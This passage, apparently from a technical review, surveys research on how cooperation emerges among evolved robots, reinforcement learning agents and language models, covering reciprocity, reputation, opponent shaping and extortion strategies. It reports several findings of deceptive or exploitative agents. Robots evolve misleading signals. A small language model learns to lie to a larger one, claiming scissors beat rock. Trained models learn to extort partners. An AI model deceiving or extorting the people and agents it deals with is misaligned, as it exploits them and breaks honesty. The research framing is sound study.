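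Perhaps the network couldn't produce the behaviour, or perhaps the behaviour didn't pay. To find out, André and Nolfi bred a robot they called Reciprocator by directly rewarding it for helping when its memory input was high and penalising it for helping when the input was low. This worked, so the network was capable of reciprocity. They then measured how it scored against a selfish robot:

| | Partner is Selfish | Partner is Reciprocator |
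|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** scores | 152 | 160 |
| **Reciprocator** scores | 147 | 173 |

Reciprocator scores 5 points lower than Selfish with a selfish partner and 13 points higher with a partner that reciprocates, so it has the advantage once it makes up a little over a quarter of the population. When the researchers inserted about one Reciprocator per generation by hand, reciprocity persisted in every run.

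So reciprocity was possible and could be beneficial, but evolution couldn't reach it. André and Nolfi bred 62 reciprocating robots that were as similar as possible to the selfish one, and even the closest differed from it in 15 places in the network. Foraging can improve one mutation at a time because each improvement brings in more food, but the parts of reciprocity have no benefit on their own. Remembering a partner's help is useless to a robot that never helps, and helping leaves a robot worse off unless its partners help in return. The few robots that showed signs of conditional helping did badly. Some focused so much on their partners that they neglected to eat, and others collided with their partners and couldn't get away.

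Starting with robots that always helped didn't solve this problem, because selection among unrelated partners removed the helping before it could become conditional. Reciprocity also didn't evolve when the researchers paired robots with clones half the time for 1,000 generations and then only with unrelated partners.

The figure of 15 mutations is specific to this network, and reciprocity exists in some animals. André and Nolfi suggest that reciprocity may start more easily where a little cooperation already exists for another reason and is more beneficial when others cooperate too. But their result is a good reason to be cautious about game models in which tit-for-tat appears through a single mutation.

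### When even clones fail

Relatedness removes the incentive to exploit a partner, but two related robots still have to evolve a way to work together. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (Bernard, André and Bredeche, 2016) describes a simulated stag hunt, a game in which each player can safely catch a hare alone or try for a stag, which takes two. A hare was worth 50 points and a stag was worth 500 to each hunter, so neither could gain by abandoning a successful joint hunt.

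In a version where one gene determined whether a robot hunted hares or stags, populations of hare hunters switched to stags in all 30 runs. When the researchers evolved a network with 410 weights instead, only one of 30 runs produced substantial stag hunting, and stags made up less than 30 per cent of the catch in that run. Pairing each robot with a clone raised the number of successful runs to six. The successful robots in the network experiments circled each other, which kept the partner in view while both moved towards the same stag. A single mutation was very unlikely to produce this behaviour.

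### Choosing a team

Engineers who evolve teams of robots can choose both which robots form a team and how the algorithm selects them. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) compared teams of identical copies with mixed teams, and selection by individual score with selection by team score. Each team had ten robots, and each combination of team type and selection method had 20 separate runs of 300 generations.

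In the most revealing task, the arena contained small tokens that one robot could push and large tokens that took two. A small token gave one point to the robot that delivered it. A large token gave one point to every member of the team, including those that hadn't helped. The results were:

| | Selection by individual score | Selection by team score |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical copies** | Mostly large tokens, higher team score | Mostly large tokens, higher team score |
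| **Mixed team** | Mostly small tokens, lower team score | Mostly large tokens, lower team score |

A large token was worth ten times as much to the team as a small one. But a robot that pushed a large token gained no more than its idle teammates, whereas one that pushed a small token scored more than its teammates. Selection on individual scores therefore favoured robots that pushed small tokens, unless the teammates were copies of one another and so couldn't displace each other's genes.

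In teams of identical copies, whether the algorithm used individual or team scores made no difference. It chose parents in proportion to their scores, so either way, a genome's chance of reproducing depended on the total score of all its copies. In mixed teams, using team scores removed the advantage of selfishness but made selection inefficient, because a robot's score then depended partly on how good its teammates were.

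Using clones also has a disadvantage, because a team of ten clones tests only one genome, while a mixed team of ten tests ten at once. When the arena contained only small tokens, mixed teams whose members were selected individually did best, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers equalised the number of genomes tested.

Mixed teams selected individually can still cooperate if the reward goes to the robots that do the work. In another experiment, each large token gave five points to each of the two robots pushing it, and these teams evolved to collect mostly large tokens. After 300 generations, the researchers instead divided the same ten points among the whole team. Cooperation quickly collapsed, and the teams' scores fell.

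The study covered only tasks in which robots gained nothing by specialising. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017) points out that mixed teams can cooperate well if each member evolves in a separate population, because members can then specialise in different roles.

Whether robots evolve to communicate honestly also depends on how their teams are formed and selected. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, gave robots a blue light they could switch on while searching for food and avoiding poison. The only disadvantage of signalling was that it attracted competitors to the food. Robots evolved useful signals when teammates were clones or when teams were selected by group score. They lit up either near food or near poison as a warning. Unrelated robots selected by individual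 score evolved to light up far from the food, which drew others away from it because they were still attracted to blue light. These groups collected less food than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

### Are copies of an AI system like clones?

A developer can run many copies of the same model, much like a team of cloned robots. But whether the copies' identical weights lead them to cooperate depends on how training uses their scores.

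Suppose two copies of a model play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each cooperates with probability *q*. Their average score is 1 + 3*q* − *q*², which rises from 1 when they never cooperate to 3 when they always do. An evolutionary algorithm that scores whole models by how they do against their own copies will therefore favour cooperation.

Reinforcement learning can instead push the same model towards defection. If each copy learns from its own reward and treats its partner's behaviour as fixed, defecting has its usual advantage of 1 + *q*, so both copies push their shared weights towards defection. If each copy learns from the sum of the two rewards, cooperating has an advantage of 3 − 2*q*. This is also the rate at which the average score rises with *q*, so training on the summed reward pushes the model towards cooperation, as selection among clones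 does.

Experiments with language models fit this calculation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), all the agents started from the same Qwen model. Those trained on their own rewards learned to exploit others, while those trained on summed rewards learned to cooperate.

Training on joint success can also be limited to one part of an agent. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), groups of five agents learned to play social dilemmas while a small network, shared by the whole group, adjusted each agent's rewards. The evolutionary algorithm selected the shared network by the group's total score and the rest of each agent by its individual score. Selecting only the shared network for group success was enough to produce cooperation, even though the agents' other networks were all different.

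Relatedness also depends on which models the copies interact with. If a model's copies deal mostly with other companies' models, and the model is selected by its own score, it is in much the same position as a robot in a mixed team. Copies working for rival customers may also have opposing goals, even though they have the same weights.

The difficulty of building reciprocity may matter less for language models than for robots that start with random networks. A language model can already follow an instruction to play something like tit-for-tat, so training doesn't have to assemble the behaviour from parts that are useless on their own.

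Coordination can still be difficult for identical copies. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), language models that knew they were playing against themselves did well when both players needed to make the same choice, but badly when they needed to make different choices. Knowing they were identical gave neither copy a reason to be the one that chose differently.

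## When do agents that learn from their own rewards cooperate?

Two agents that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma and learn only from their own rewards usually end up defecting in every round. The repeated game has cooperative equilibria, but they depend on each agent responding to the other's moves, which agents don't do when they start learning.

### Why independent learners defect

Suppose two independent learners play the repeated donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. They know nothing at first, so each cooperates at random half the time. On average, a learner earns 0.5 in a round where it cooperates and 1.5 in a round where it defects. Its partner's later moves don't depend on what it does now, so defecting is better by exactly 1, the cost of helping, however much weight the learner gives to future rewards.

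Defecting earns a learner more against any partner that ignores its moves, whether that partner always cooperates, always defects or does something in between. So both learners defect more and more often. Once they defect nearly all the time, a learner that tries cooperating loses 1 and gets nothing back, so it keeps learning that defection is better.

Against a partner that reciprocates, a learner can get more reward by cooperating than by defecting. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) calculates the value of three strategies against tit-for-tat when each round has 0.99 times the weight of the one before. With the paper's payoffs (0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3), always cooperating is worth 20, alternating about 0.15, and always defecting −19.5. A learner that kept meeting tit-for-tat would therefore learn to cooperate.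 But its partner would have to learn tit-for-tat first, and the partner gains nothing by returning cooperation while the learner still plays at random. Independent learners also ignore how their own play affects what their partner learns, an effect that opponent shaping uses.

Learners sometimes appear to cooperate only because they have explored too little. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses two learners in a single-round donation game who start with the same optimistic estimates. If they rarely deviate from their preferred action, they can keep cooperating most of the time, because they never correctly estimate the value of defecting. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, this cooperation disappears once they choose at random on more than about 29 per cent of moves.

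### When cooperation takes many steps

Like the robots that had to evolve helping from scratch, learners often have to discover how to cooperate as well as whether cooperating benefits them. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a class of games in which agents must learn both.

In a sequential social dilemma, cooperation and defection are whole policies. The researcher sorts policies into the two kinds by some measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and then has them play each other. The average total rewards fill in a table like the one for the prisoner's dilemma. The game is a sequential social dilemma if *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and if agents also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (*T* > *R*, so exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with it) or fear (*P* > *S*,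 so defecting is safer against a defector). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, while the stag hunt has only fear.

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners in two such games. In Gathering, the agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns nothing, but removing it leaves all the apples to the other agent, so the researchers treated frequent firing as defection. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and much less when apples were plentiful.

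In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when they could be farther away and still get the reward. Some pairs met up before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

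The researchers then varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, even though both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The extra capacity mainly helped agents learn whichever behaviour was harder. In Gathering that was defection, because hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples. In Wolfpack it was cooperation, because coordinating a hunt is harder than catching prey alone.

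Greater capacity therefore doesn't by itself favour cooperation or defection. These networks were also tiny (the standard one had two layers of 32 units), and the effect may not continue once agents can learn both behaviours well. The payoffs should then matter more than how hard each behaviour is to learn.

### Changing what agents want

One remedy is to give agents preferences about what others receive. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments with this remedy, using groups of five agents in two games that became standard tests. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once agents have stripped it bare. In both games, an agent can give up 1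 point to take 50 away from another agent. Agents without preferences about what others receive did badly in both games.

The researchers replaced each agent's reward *r* with

*u* = *r* − *α* × (average shortfall) − *β* × (average lead)

The shortfall is how far the agent's recent income is below another agent's, and the lead is how far it is above. Each is averaged over the other four agents, and any agent with no gap in that direction counts as zero. Hughes and colleagues compared the two penalties to envy and guilt, and got their best results with *α* = 5 and *β* = 0.05.

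Suppose one agent in Cleanup has a recent income of 10 and the four agents that clean have 2 each. The free rider's average lead is 8, so guilt lowers its reward by 0.4 at each step. Each cleaner is 8 behind one agent and level with three, an average shortfall of 2, so envy would lower its reward by 10.

Guilt solved the dilemma in Cleanup. When all five agents in a group had it, two of them regularly cleaned the river. Envy didn't help there, because fining a free rider doesn't teach it to clean. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could make the whole group harvest sustainably by fining those who took too much, though the group lost a large part of its income to fines.

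The penalties work partly because they arrive quickly. Inequality shows up at once, but the damage from overharvesting comes much later, when a learner can hardly connect it to its earlier actions. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

In these experiments, cooperation is partly built in. The designers made the agents dislike inequality and let them see each other's incomes. The agents then worked out who would clean and whom to fine. The guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so nearly every agent in the group had to share their preference.

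*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combined concern for others' rewards with concern for equality. It rewarded agents for a kind of average of everyone's future income that falls when incomes are unequal. In one version, incomes of 9 and 1 count as 1.8, while two incomes of 5 count as 5. These agents earned more in total, and shared it more equally, than agents with inequity aversion. But their reward is even closer to a shared reward, which removes much of the dilemma.

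Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution could produce such preferences without a designer. Wang and colleagues tested this in the same two games by evolving small networks that turned everyone's recent rewards into extra reward for an agent. In one version, each agent had its own network, which was selected by that agent's score, and agents were matched at random. These agents did no better than ordinary learners in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Evolution favored selfish preferences, as the theory of natural selection predicts.

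Cooperation did evolve when agents shared a network selected at the group level, and also when the algorithm ranked agents by how cooperative they had been and grouped similar agents together. In Cleanup, the evolved networks rewarded agents when others received rewards, while Harvest seemed to need something more complicated. The preferences emerged through evolution, but the researchers had set up the matching or selection that favored them.

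### Giving the future more weight

In a September 2026 analysis, Geng and colleagues keep the rewards unchanged and ask how much learners must care about the future to cooperate. The discount factor, *γ*, is the weight a learner gives the next round's reward relative to this round's. They count cooperation as stable under learning if, in every situation an agent can observe, the action its strategy prescribes earns strictly more in the long run than any other action, given what the other agents do.

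When two learners that remember the last round play win-stay, lose-shift, one that defects after mutual cooperation gets *b* instead of *b* − *c*. Both defect in the next round and get nothing, then cooperate again. The defector therefore gains *c* now and loses *b* − *c* one round later. Defecting lowers its total discounted reward if the discount factor *γ* satisfies *γ*(*b* − *c*) > *c*, or *γ* > *c*/(*b* − *c*). With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, *γ* must be above one half. If *b* is no more than twice *c*, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

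Grim has a lower threshold, *γ* > *c*/*b*, because its punishment lasts forever. But this also means that one exploratory defection ends cooperation for good, and the learners in the simulations settled on win-stay, lose-shift instead. Tit-for-tat fails the test because it retaliates after a partner's defection, while a learner facing tit-for-tat does better by always cooperating if *γ* is above *c*/*b* and by always defecting if it is below.

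The same method gives conditions for other settings:

| What links present and future | Cooperation is stable if | With the simulations' numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The partner remembers the last round | *γ* > *c*/(*b* − *c*) | *γ* above 0.25 |
| Others see a player's reputation with probability *q* | *γq* > *c*/*b* | *γ* above 0.22 |
| Defection lowers the benefit of helping from *b*₁ to *b*₂ | *γ* > *c*/(*b*₁ − *b*₂) | *γ* above 0.33 |
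| Defection in a group of *k* lowers the return on contributions from *r*₁ to *r*₂ | *k* < *r*₁ + *γ*(*r*₁ − *r*₂) | groups of up to four |

In the last two settings, the environment stays productive only while agents cooperate. Learners can then sustain cooperation without remembering anything about each other, because an agent that defects reduces its own future rewards. Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups, where each agent has less influence on what happens.

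These conditions show when cooperation will last, but not whether learners will find it, because constant defection is usually stable too. In the main simulations, with 100 runs per setting, the learners started with estimates that favoured defection but still moved to cooperation on average. Chance helped, because each update used a limited batch of experiences, and random variation in a batch could push the learners out of defection. This variation shrinks with the square root of the batch size. In a stag hunt, learners with small batches soon switched to cooperation, while those with large batches kept defecting.

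The simulations set *γ* at 0.999, far above the thresholds, so they are a favourable case for cooperation. They are still about the closest the evidence comes to emergent cooperation in the repeated donation game, because the designers added memory of one round and a long horizon but no rewards that favoured cooperation.

Agents that give more weight to the future favour whichever behaviour has the delayed benefit, which isn't always cooperation. In the 2017 experiments by Leibo and colleagues, such agents defected more in both Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, this is probably because firing the beam earns nothing at first but brings rewards later, when the rival is gone. In the repeated donation game, patience favours cooperation instead, because defecting brings an immediate gain and the punishment follows.

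### Reputation rules that agents learn

Many experiments with reputation fix in advance what counts as good behaviour. In Geng and colleagues' simulation, for example, helping always earned a good reputation, and agents automatically refused to help anyone with a bad one. They only had to learn whether to help those with a good reputation. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents also learn the rules for judging behaviour.

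The COOPER method gives each of ten agents a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at zero. At every step, an agent combines its scores with those of its neighbours in a social network. It then plays a random partner, choosing its action based on the partner's score and its own apparent reputation. Finally, it updates the partner's score from their last two encounters. The game's rewards train all three parts together, so the designers never specify that a high score is good or that helping should raise it.

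With *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3, COOPER agents learned to cooperate in three kinds of network, over six runs. Cooperation was highest in networks with a few well-connected hubs and lowest where every agent was connected to every other. Ordinary learners ended up defecting even when helping cost only 0.1. In a more complex game, where agents move around a grid and can pick up coins at another's expense, COOPER increased cooperation only moderately.

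The agents develop their own standards of judgement, but the designers built in the practice of judging and gossiping. They also made agents share their scores honestly and added a training term that pulls each agent's scores towards its neighbours' average. Cooperation fell substantially when Song and colleagues removed the gossip, and it never emerged when they removed the updates from direct experience.

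Under the standards that emerged in the fully connected network, agents tended to defect against partners they had recently cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected against. These standards are nearly the opposite of the norms that theorists expect to sustain cooperation, and a habitual defector might easily exploit them.

COOPER agents exploited others a little. In a mixed population of agents with fixed strategies, one COOPER agent learned to cooperate reliably with partners that took its reputation into account and slightly less often with those that cooperated unconditionally. Always defecting against the unconditional cooperators would have damaged its reputation with the other agents.

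### Who meets whom

Who interacts with whom affects cooperation even when agents have no reputations to maintain. In August 2026, Son and colleagues reported simulations of 32 learners connected by a network. Each learner played randomly chosen neighbours and saw only the opponent's previous action. They ran 100 networks of each of three types for 100,000 rounds, with the benefit of cooperation set at five times its cost.

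Dense networks produced defection. In networks where each pair of agents had the same chance of a link, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that chance exceeded 20 per cent. In the networks with hubs, mutual defection often exceeded 80 per cent of interactions when the average distance between two agents was below 2.5 steps, but never rose above 60 per cent when it was more than 3.

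Son and colleagues give two reasons. An agent with many neighbours keeps meeting different strategies, so it plays fewer rounds in a row against partners that retaliate. This has much the same effect as lowering *γ*. With their payoffs, cooperating with tit-for-tat has no advantage once *γ* falls to 0.2. Shorter paths between agents also let defection spread faster. Geng and colleagues likewise found that learners reached cooperation sooner in sparse networks, but they attribute this to the greater random variation in smaller batches of experience. Both explanations may be partly right.

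Letting agents choose their partners also helped, because they could seek out others with a cooperative record. But telling them who their opponent was could undo this benefit. When agents saw the opponent's identity and only its last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent of interactions, averaged over 20 runs. It recovered to more than 50 per cent when they saw the last five or ten actions.

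The problem was that being able to identify other agents helped defectors more than cooperators. A defector only had to learn to exploit the one agent it selected, while a cooperator was selected by many agents and had to learn separately to retaliate against each one that exploited it. With a longer record, agents could instead learn a general response to bad behaviour.

No one gave the agents in these experiments a preference for cooperation, so any cooperation was emergent. But it depended heavily on which agents the researchers let interact and what information they gave them.

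### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Most of these results measure how well agents cooperate with the partners they learned alongside, which is weak evidence that they would cooperate with anyone else. If all the agents cooperate by the end of training, their scores don't show whether they would retaliate against a defector or let it exploit them. Agents can also come to rely on their training partners' habits, so cooperation may fail with a partner that behaves differently.

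Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, designed a set of tests for this problem. Agents can train without limit in a given world, such as Cleanup or Harvest. They are then tested in the same world, without further training, alongside a background population of strangers they have never met. In some tests the strangers are a minority, which shows whether the group keeps cooperating when strangers join. In others the trained agents are the minority and have to fit in with the strangers' conventions. Another kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

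The first version of Melting Pot had more than 80 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded this to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 worlds. COOPER's trials with fixed strategies are a less demanding test, because the agent learned its behaviour while playing those same partners.

Agents can score well in Melting Pot by exploiting the background population rather than cooperating with it, because the main score is the average reward of the agents being tested. Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring the background population's rewards too, as a sign of how the agents might affect people. The tests keep the physical world familiar, so they measure how well agents adapt to new partners rather than to new tasks.

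The first round of tests included agents trained on the group's total reward, which normally makes cooperation easy to learn. Leibo and colleagues found that these agents often coped less well with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their own rewards. A likely reason is that agents with a shared reward never meet a partner during training that gains by exploiting them, so they don't learn how to deal with one.

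## Can agents that influence each other's learning reach cooperation?

Independent learners end up defecting partly because each one treats its partner's behaviour as fixed. A learner that accounts for its partner's learning could try to teach the partner to cooperate, but it could also teach the partner to accept a bad deal.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can guarantee itself the larger share of the gains from cooperation, whatever the other player does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection gives each player 1 per round. In one of their examples, the extortioner's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the partner's does:

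own score − 1 = 3 × (partner's score − 1)

The strategy needs to remember only the last round. The third column of the table compares the extortioner's chance of cooperating next with its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Change from last round | (Own payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
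| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the changes in the third column must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. Each number in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so the last column also averages zero and the formula holds. The partner can affect how often each row occurs, but can't make either average differ from zero.

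If the partner always cooperates, only the outcomes in the first and third rows occur, and in the long run the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner then averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the partner averages 21/11, or about 1.91.

The partner does best by always cooperating with the extortioner, even though it earns less than the 3 it would get from fair cooperation. The formula gives it 1 plus a quarter of whatever the two players together earn above 2, so it can raise its own score only by raising the total. Retaliating lowers the total, because each defection reduces what the two earn in that round and makes the extortioner less likely to cooperate in the next. A partner that always defects gets 1, one that cooperates at random half the time gets 1.52 (and the extortioner 2.56), and one that always cooperates gets 1.91.

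The extortioner can't demand too much. If it takes five times its partner's gains instead of three times, a fully cooperative partner gets only 1.59, and the partner's reason to cooperate disappears as this factor grows. With a factor of one, the same family of strategies includes tit-for-tat.

Press and Dyson argue that an extortioner's partner will end up cooperating fully if it keeps making small changes to improve its own score, as happened in all their simulations. A partner that knows it is being extorted can refuse to cooperate, hurting both players, in the hope of a better offer, but this won't work if the extortioner never changes its strategy.

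Extortioners do badly against each other, because two players can both enforce the formula only if each scores 1, as if they always defected. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that such strategies are therefore unstable under evolution. Extortioners could do better by recognising each other, but only until their opponents evolved to counteract this.

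Extortion can still work on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which an extortionate program outscored a generous one when the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortioners scored higher than they would have under mutual cooperation. *Outlearning extortioners* argues for resisting extortion, because an unbending partner can push a learning extortioner towards fairness.

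### Looking one learning step ahead

Opponent shaping means acting to influence how another agent learns, not only how it responds now. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early method, LOLA, for agents that learn by gradient steps, which are small changes to a policy in the direction that raises reward fastest.

A LOLA learner considers the reward it would get after the partner's next learning step, including the effect of its own policy on that step. If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the two agents' policies and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are their expected rewards, the LOLA learner changes *θ*₁ in proportion to

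∂*V*₁/∂*θ*₁ + *η* × (∂*V*₁/∂*θ*₂) × (∂²*V*₂/∂*θ*₁∂*θ*₂)

The first term is the independent learner's update. In the second term, *η* is the size of the partner's learning step. The next factor is how much the learner gains from a change in the partner's policy, and the last is how much the learner's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns.

Suppose two agents play a long donation game with benefit *b* = 3 and cost *c* = 1. The partner cooperates with probability *q* = 0.1, and the learner's probability of cooperating is higher by *r* after the partner has cooperated. Cooperating costs the partner 1 and brings back 3*r*, so the partner learns to cooperate more if *r* is above 1/3. An independent learner ignores its effect on the partner's learning and treats *q* as fixed. Raising *r* then only makes it cooperate more often, which lowers its reward by 0.1 per unit of *r*, so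 it learns not to reciprocate.

For a LOLA learner with *r* near zero and *η* = 0.1, the second term is 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9, which outweighs the loss of 0.1. The LOLA learner therefore starts to reciprocate even while its partner hardly ever cooperates. In a single round of this game there is nothing to reciprocate, so the second term is zero and the LOLA learner defects like any other learner.

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of LOLA learners and 50 pairs of independent learners on a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06 per round, while the independent learners played it 21 per cent of the time and averaged −1.98. In the Coin Game, picking up a coin of the other agent's colour earns 1 point but makes the other agent lose 2. About 80 per cent of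 the coins LOLA learners picked up were their own colour, while independent learners picked up coins of either colour indiscriminately.

A LOLA learner has to know its partner's policy and payoffs, and it assumes that the partner is an independent learner. When LOLA learners had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour, the share of coins they picked up that were their own colour fell to about 60 per cent.

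LOLA assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is false whenever two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. When a LOLA learner was paired with an independent learner, it scored −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two independent learners, but the LOLA learner gained more.

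### From extortion to cooperation

LOLA's success in producing cooperation is surprising, since each learner tries to influence its partner only for its own benefit. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. Its learning-aware agents play a series of games against the same partner and try to maximise their total reward over the series. When the partner is an independent learner, it updates its policy after each batch of games, so a learning-aware agent can discover how its own moves affect what the partner learns.

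1. **Independent learners are open to extortion.** Learning-aware agents trained against independent learners developed strategies like Press and Dyson's, even when they started out always defecting.
2. **Mutual extortion turns into cooperation.** Two agents that had learned to extort became cooperative when they trained against each other. Two of Press and Dyson's extortioners earn 1 each, but either one could get 1.91 by giving in, so each has a reason to become more cooperative.
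3. **Both kinds of partner are needed.** Groups that mixed independent and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection, because no one updated during a series and so no one could see that reciprocating would change what others learned.

In a group that mixes agents that influence others' learning with independent learners, the influencing agents learn to extort instead of always defecting by playing the independent learners. They then move from extortion to cooperation by playing each other. Always defecting is a Nash equilibrium in the ordinary repeated game, but not in this mixed group.

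This also explains when LOLA works. A LOLA learner simulates an independent learner that starts from the real partner's current policy. If it looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated partner stays close to the real one, so the LOLA learner gets both kinds of experience at once. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA look many steps ahead, the simulated partner drifted away from the real one. The two learners then tried to extort each other, and both did badly.

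The result also held for neural networks that had to infer from a partner's behaviour what kind of agent it was. In a two-player version of Cleanup, learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less than agents trained by earlier methods. Learning-aware agents trained only with independent learners got their partners to do more of the cleaning.

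### Cooperation from a mixture of partners

Meulemans and colleagues had to designate some agents as fast learners and others as slow ones. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues showed that one agent can be both. Their agents are sequence models, neural networks that choose each move based on the whole history of the game. Such networks can learn in context, which means they adapt within one game without changing their weights. An agent can therefore learn quickly about its partner during a game, while training changes its weights slowly over many games.

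The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. No one told the agent which kind of partner it had.

Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. In one, a standard method, each agent tried to increase its own reward. In the other, the agent learned to predict how games would unfold, simulated the next 15 rounds and favoured moves that led to higher rewards. Over ten runs, agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other.

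They then changed the set-up in two ways, and both changes led to mutual defection:

- **Labels.** When an agent could see its partner's fixed strategy, or a label showing that the partner was another learner, it no longer had to work out whom it was facing.
- **No random strategies.** When agents trained only against another learner, they had no variety of partners to adapt to. (For the predictive method, the researchers also replaced the games used in its initial training with random moves, so this comparison changed two things at once.)

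Cooperation failed when agents had labels that told them more about their partner. According to Weis and colleagues, these agents had no need to learn to adapt during a game, and an agent that doesn't adapt can't be influenced in the way that leads to cooperation.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained agents one stage at a time. Agents trained only against random strategies learned to identify a partner's strategy and find the best response within a game. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt. The extortioner averaged about 1.25 per round with the standard method and about 0.9 with the predictive method, compared with the 1 available from mutual cooperation.

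Finally, the researchers paired two extortioners and let both learn. Each made the other more cooperative during a game, and training then reinforced that cooperation. Pairs trained by the predictive method settled on cooperation. Some pairs trained by the standard method cooperated at first but later went back to defecting, so this last step is less reliable than the earlier ones.

### Training language models to reciprocate

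Language models also learn in context and have seen far more varied behaviour than a small network, but training them on their own rewards still makes them greedy. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* found this in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, in three games of ten rounds each. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the researchers called the moves A and B to hide which game it was, all the models cooperated more at first and gradually learned to defect.

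The other two games involve dividing items. In Trust-and-Split, each player privately gets rock, paper or scissors. Ten coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. If both players always claim everything, each gets five coins per round and averages 27.5 points. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, each averages 50.

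The trained models told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins, but they could also learn to lie. A small Qwen model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to a low level of reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted.

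To prevent greedy behaviour, the researchers used an opponent-shaping method called Advantage Alignment. LOLA's cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment changes only the score that training gives each move:

*A*₁ + *βγ* × (weighted sum of the agent's past advantages) × *A*₂

An advantage measures how much better a move turned out than the average alternative. *A*₁ is the agent's own advantage from its current move, and *A*₂ is the partner's. The number *β* sets the strength of the added term, and *γ* gives older rounds less weight.

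Suppose *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.9, and cooperating now would cost the agent 1 and benefit its partner by 3. If the agent's advantages in the last two rounds were −1 and then −2, their weighted sum is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × (−1) = −2.61. The score for cooperating is then −1 + 0.45 × (−2.61) × 3, or about −4.5, so training discourages it. If the past advantages were +1 and +2 instead, the score would be about +2.5, and training would encourage cooperation. The agent learns to help its partner when its own recent advantages have been positive and to withhold help when they have been negative.

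In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with partners that always cooperate, and lost little more than the first round to permanent defectors. Their average scores in the other two games were:

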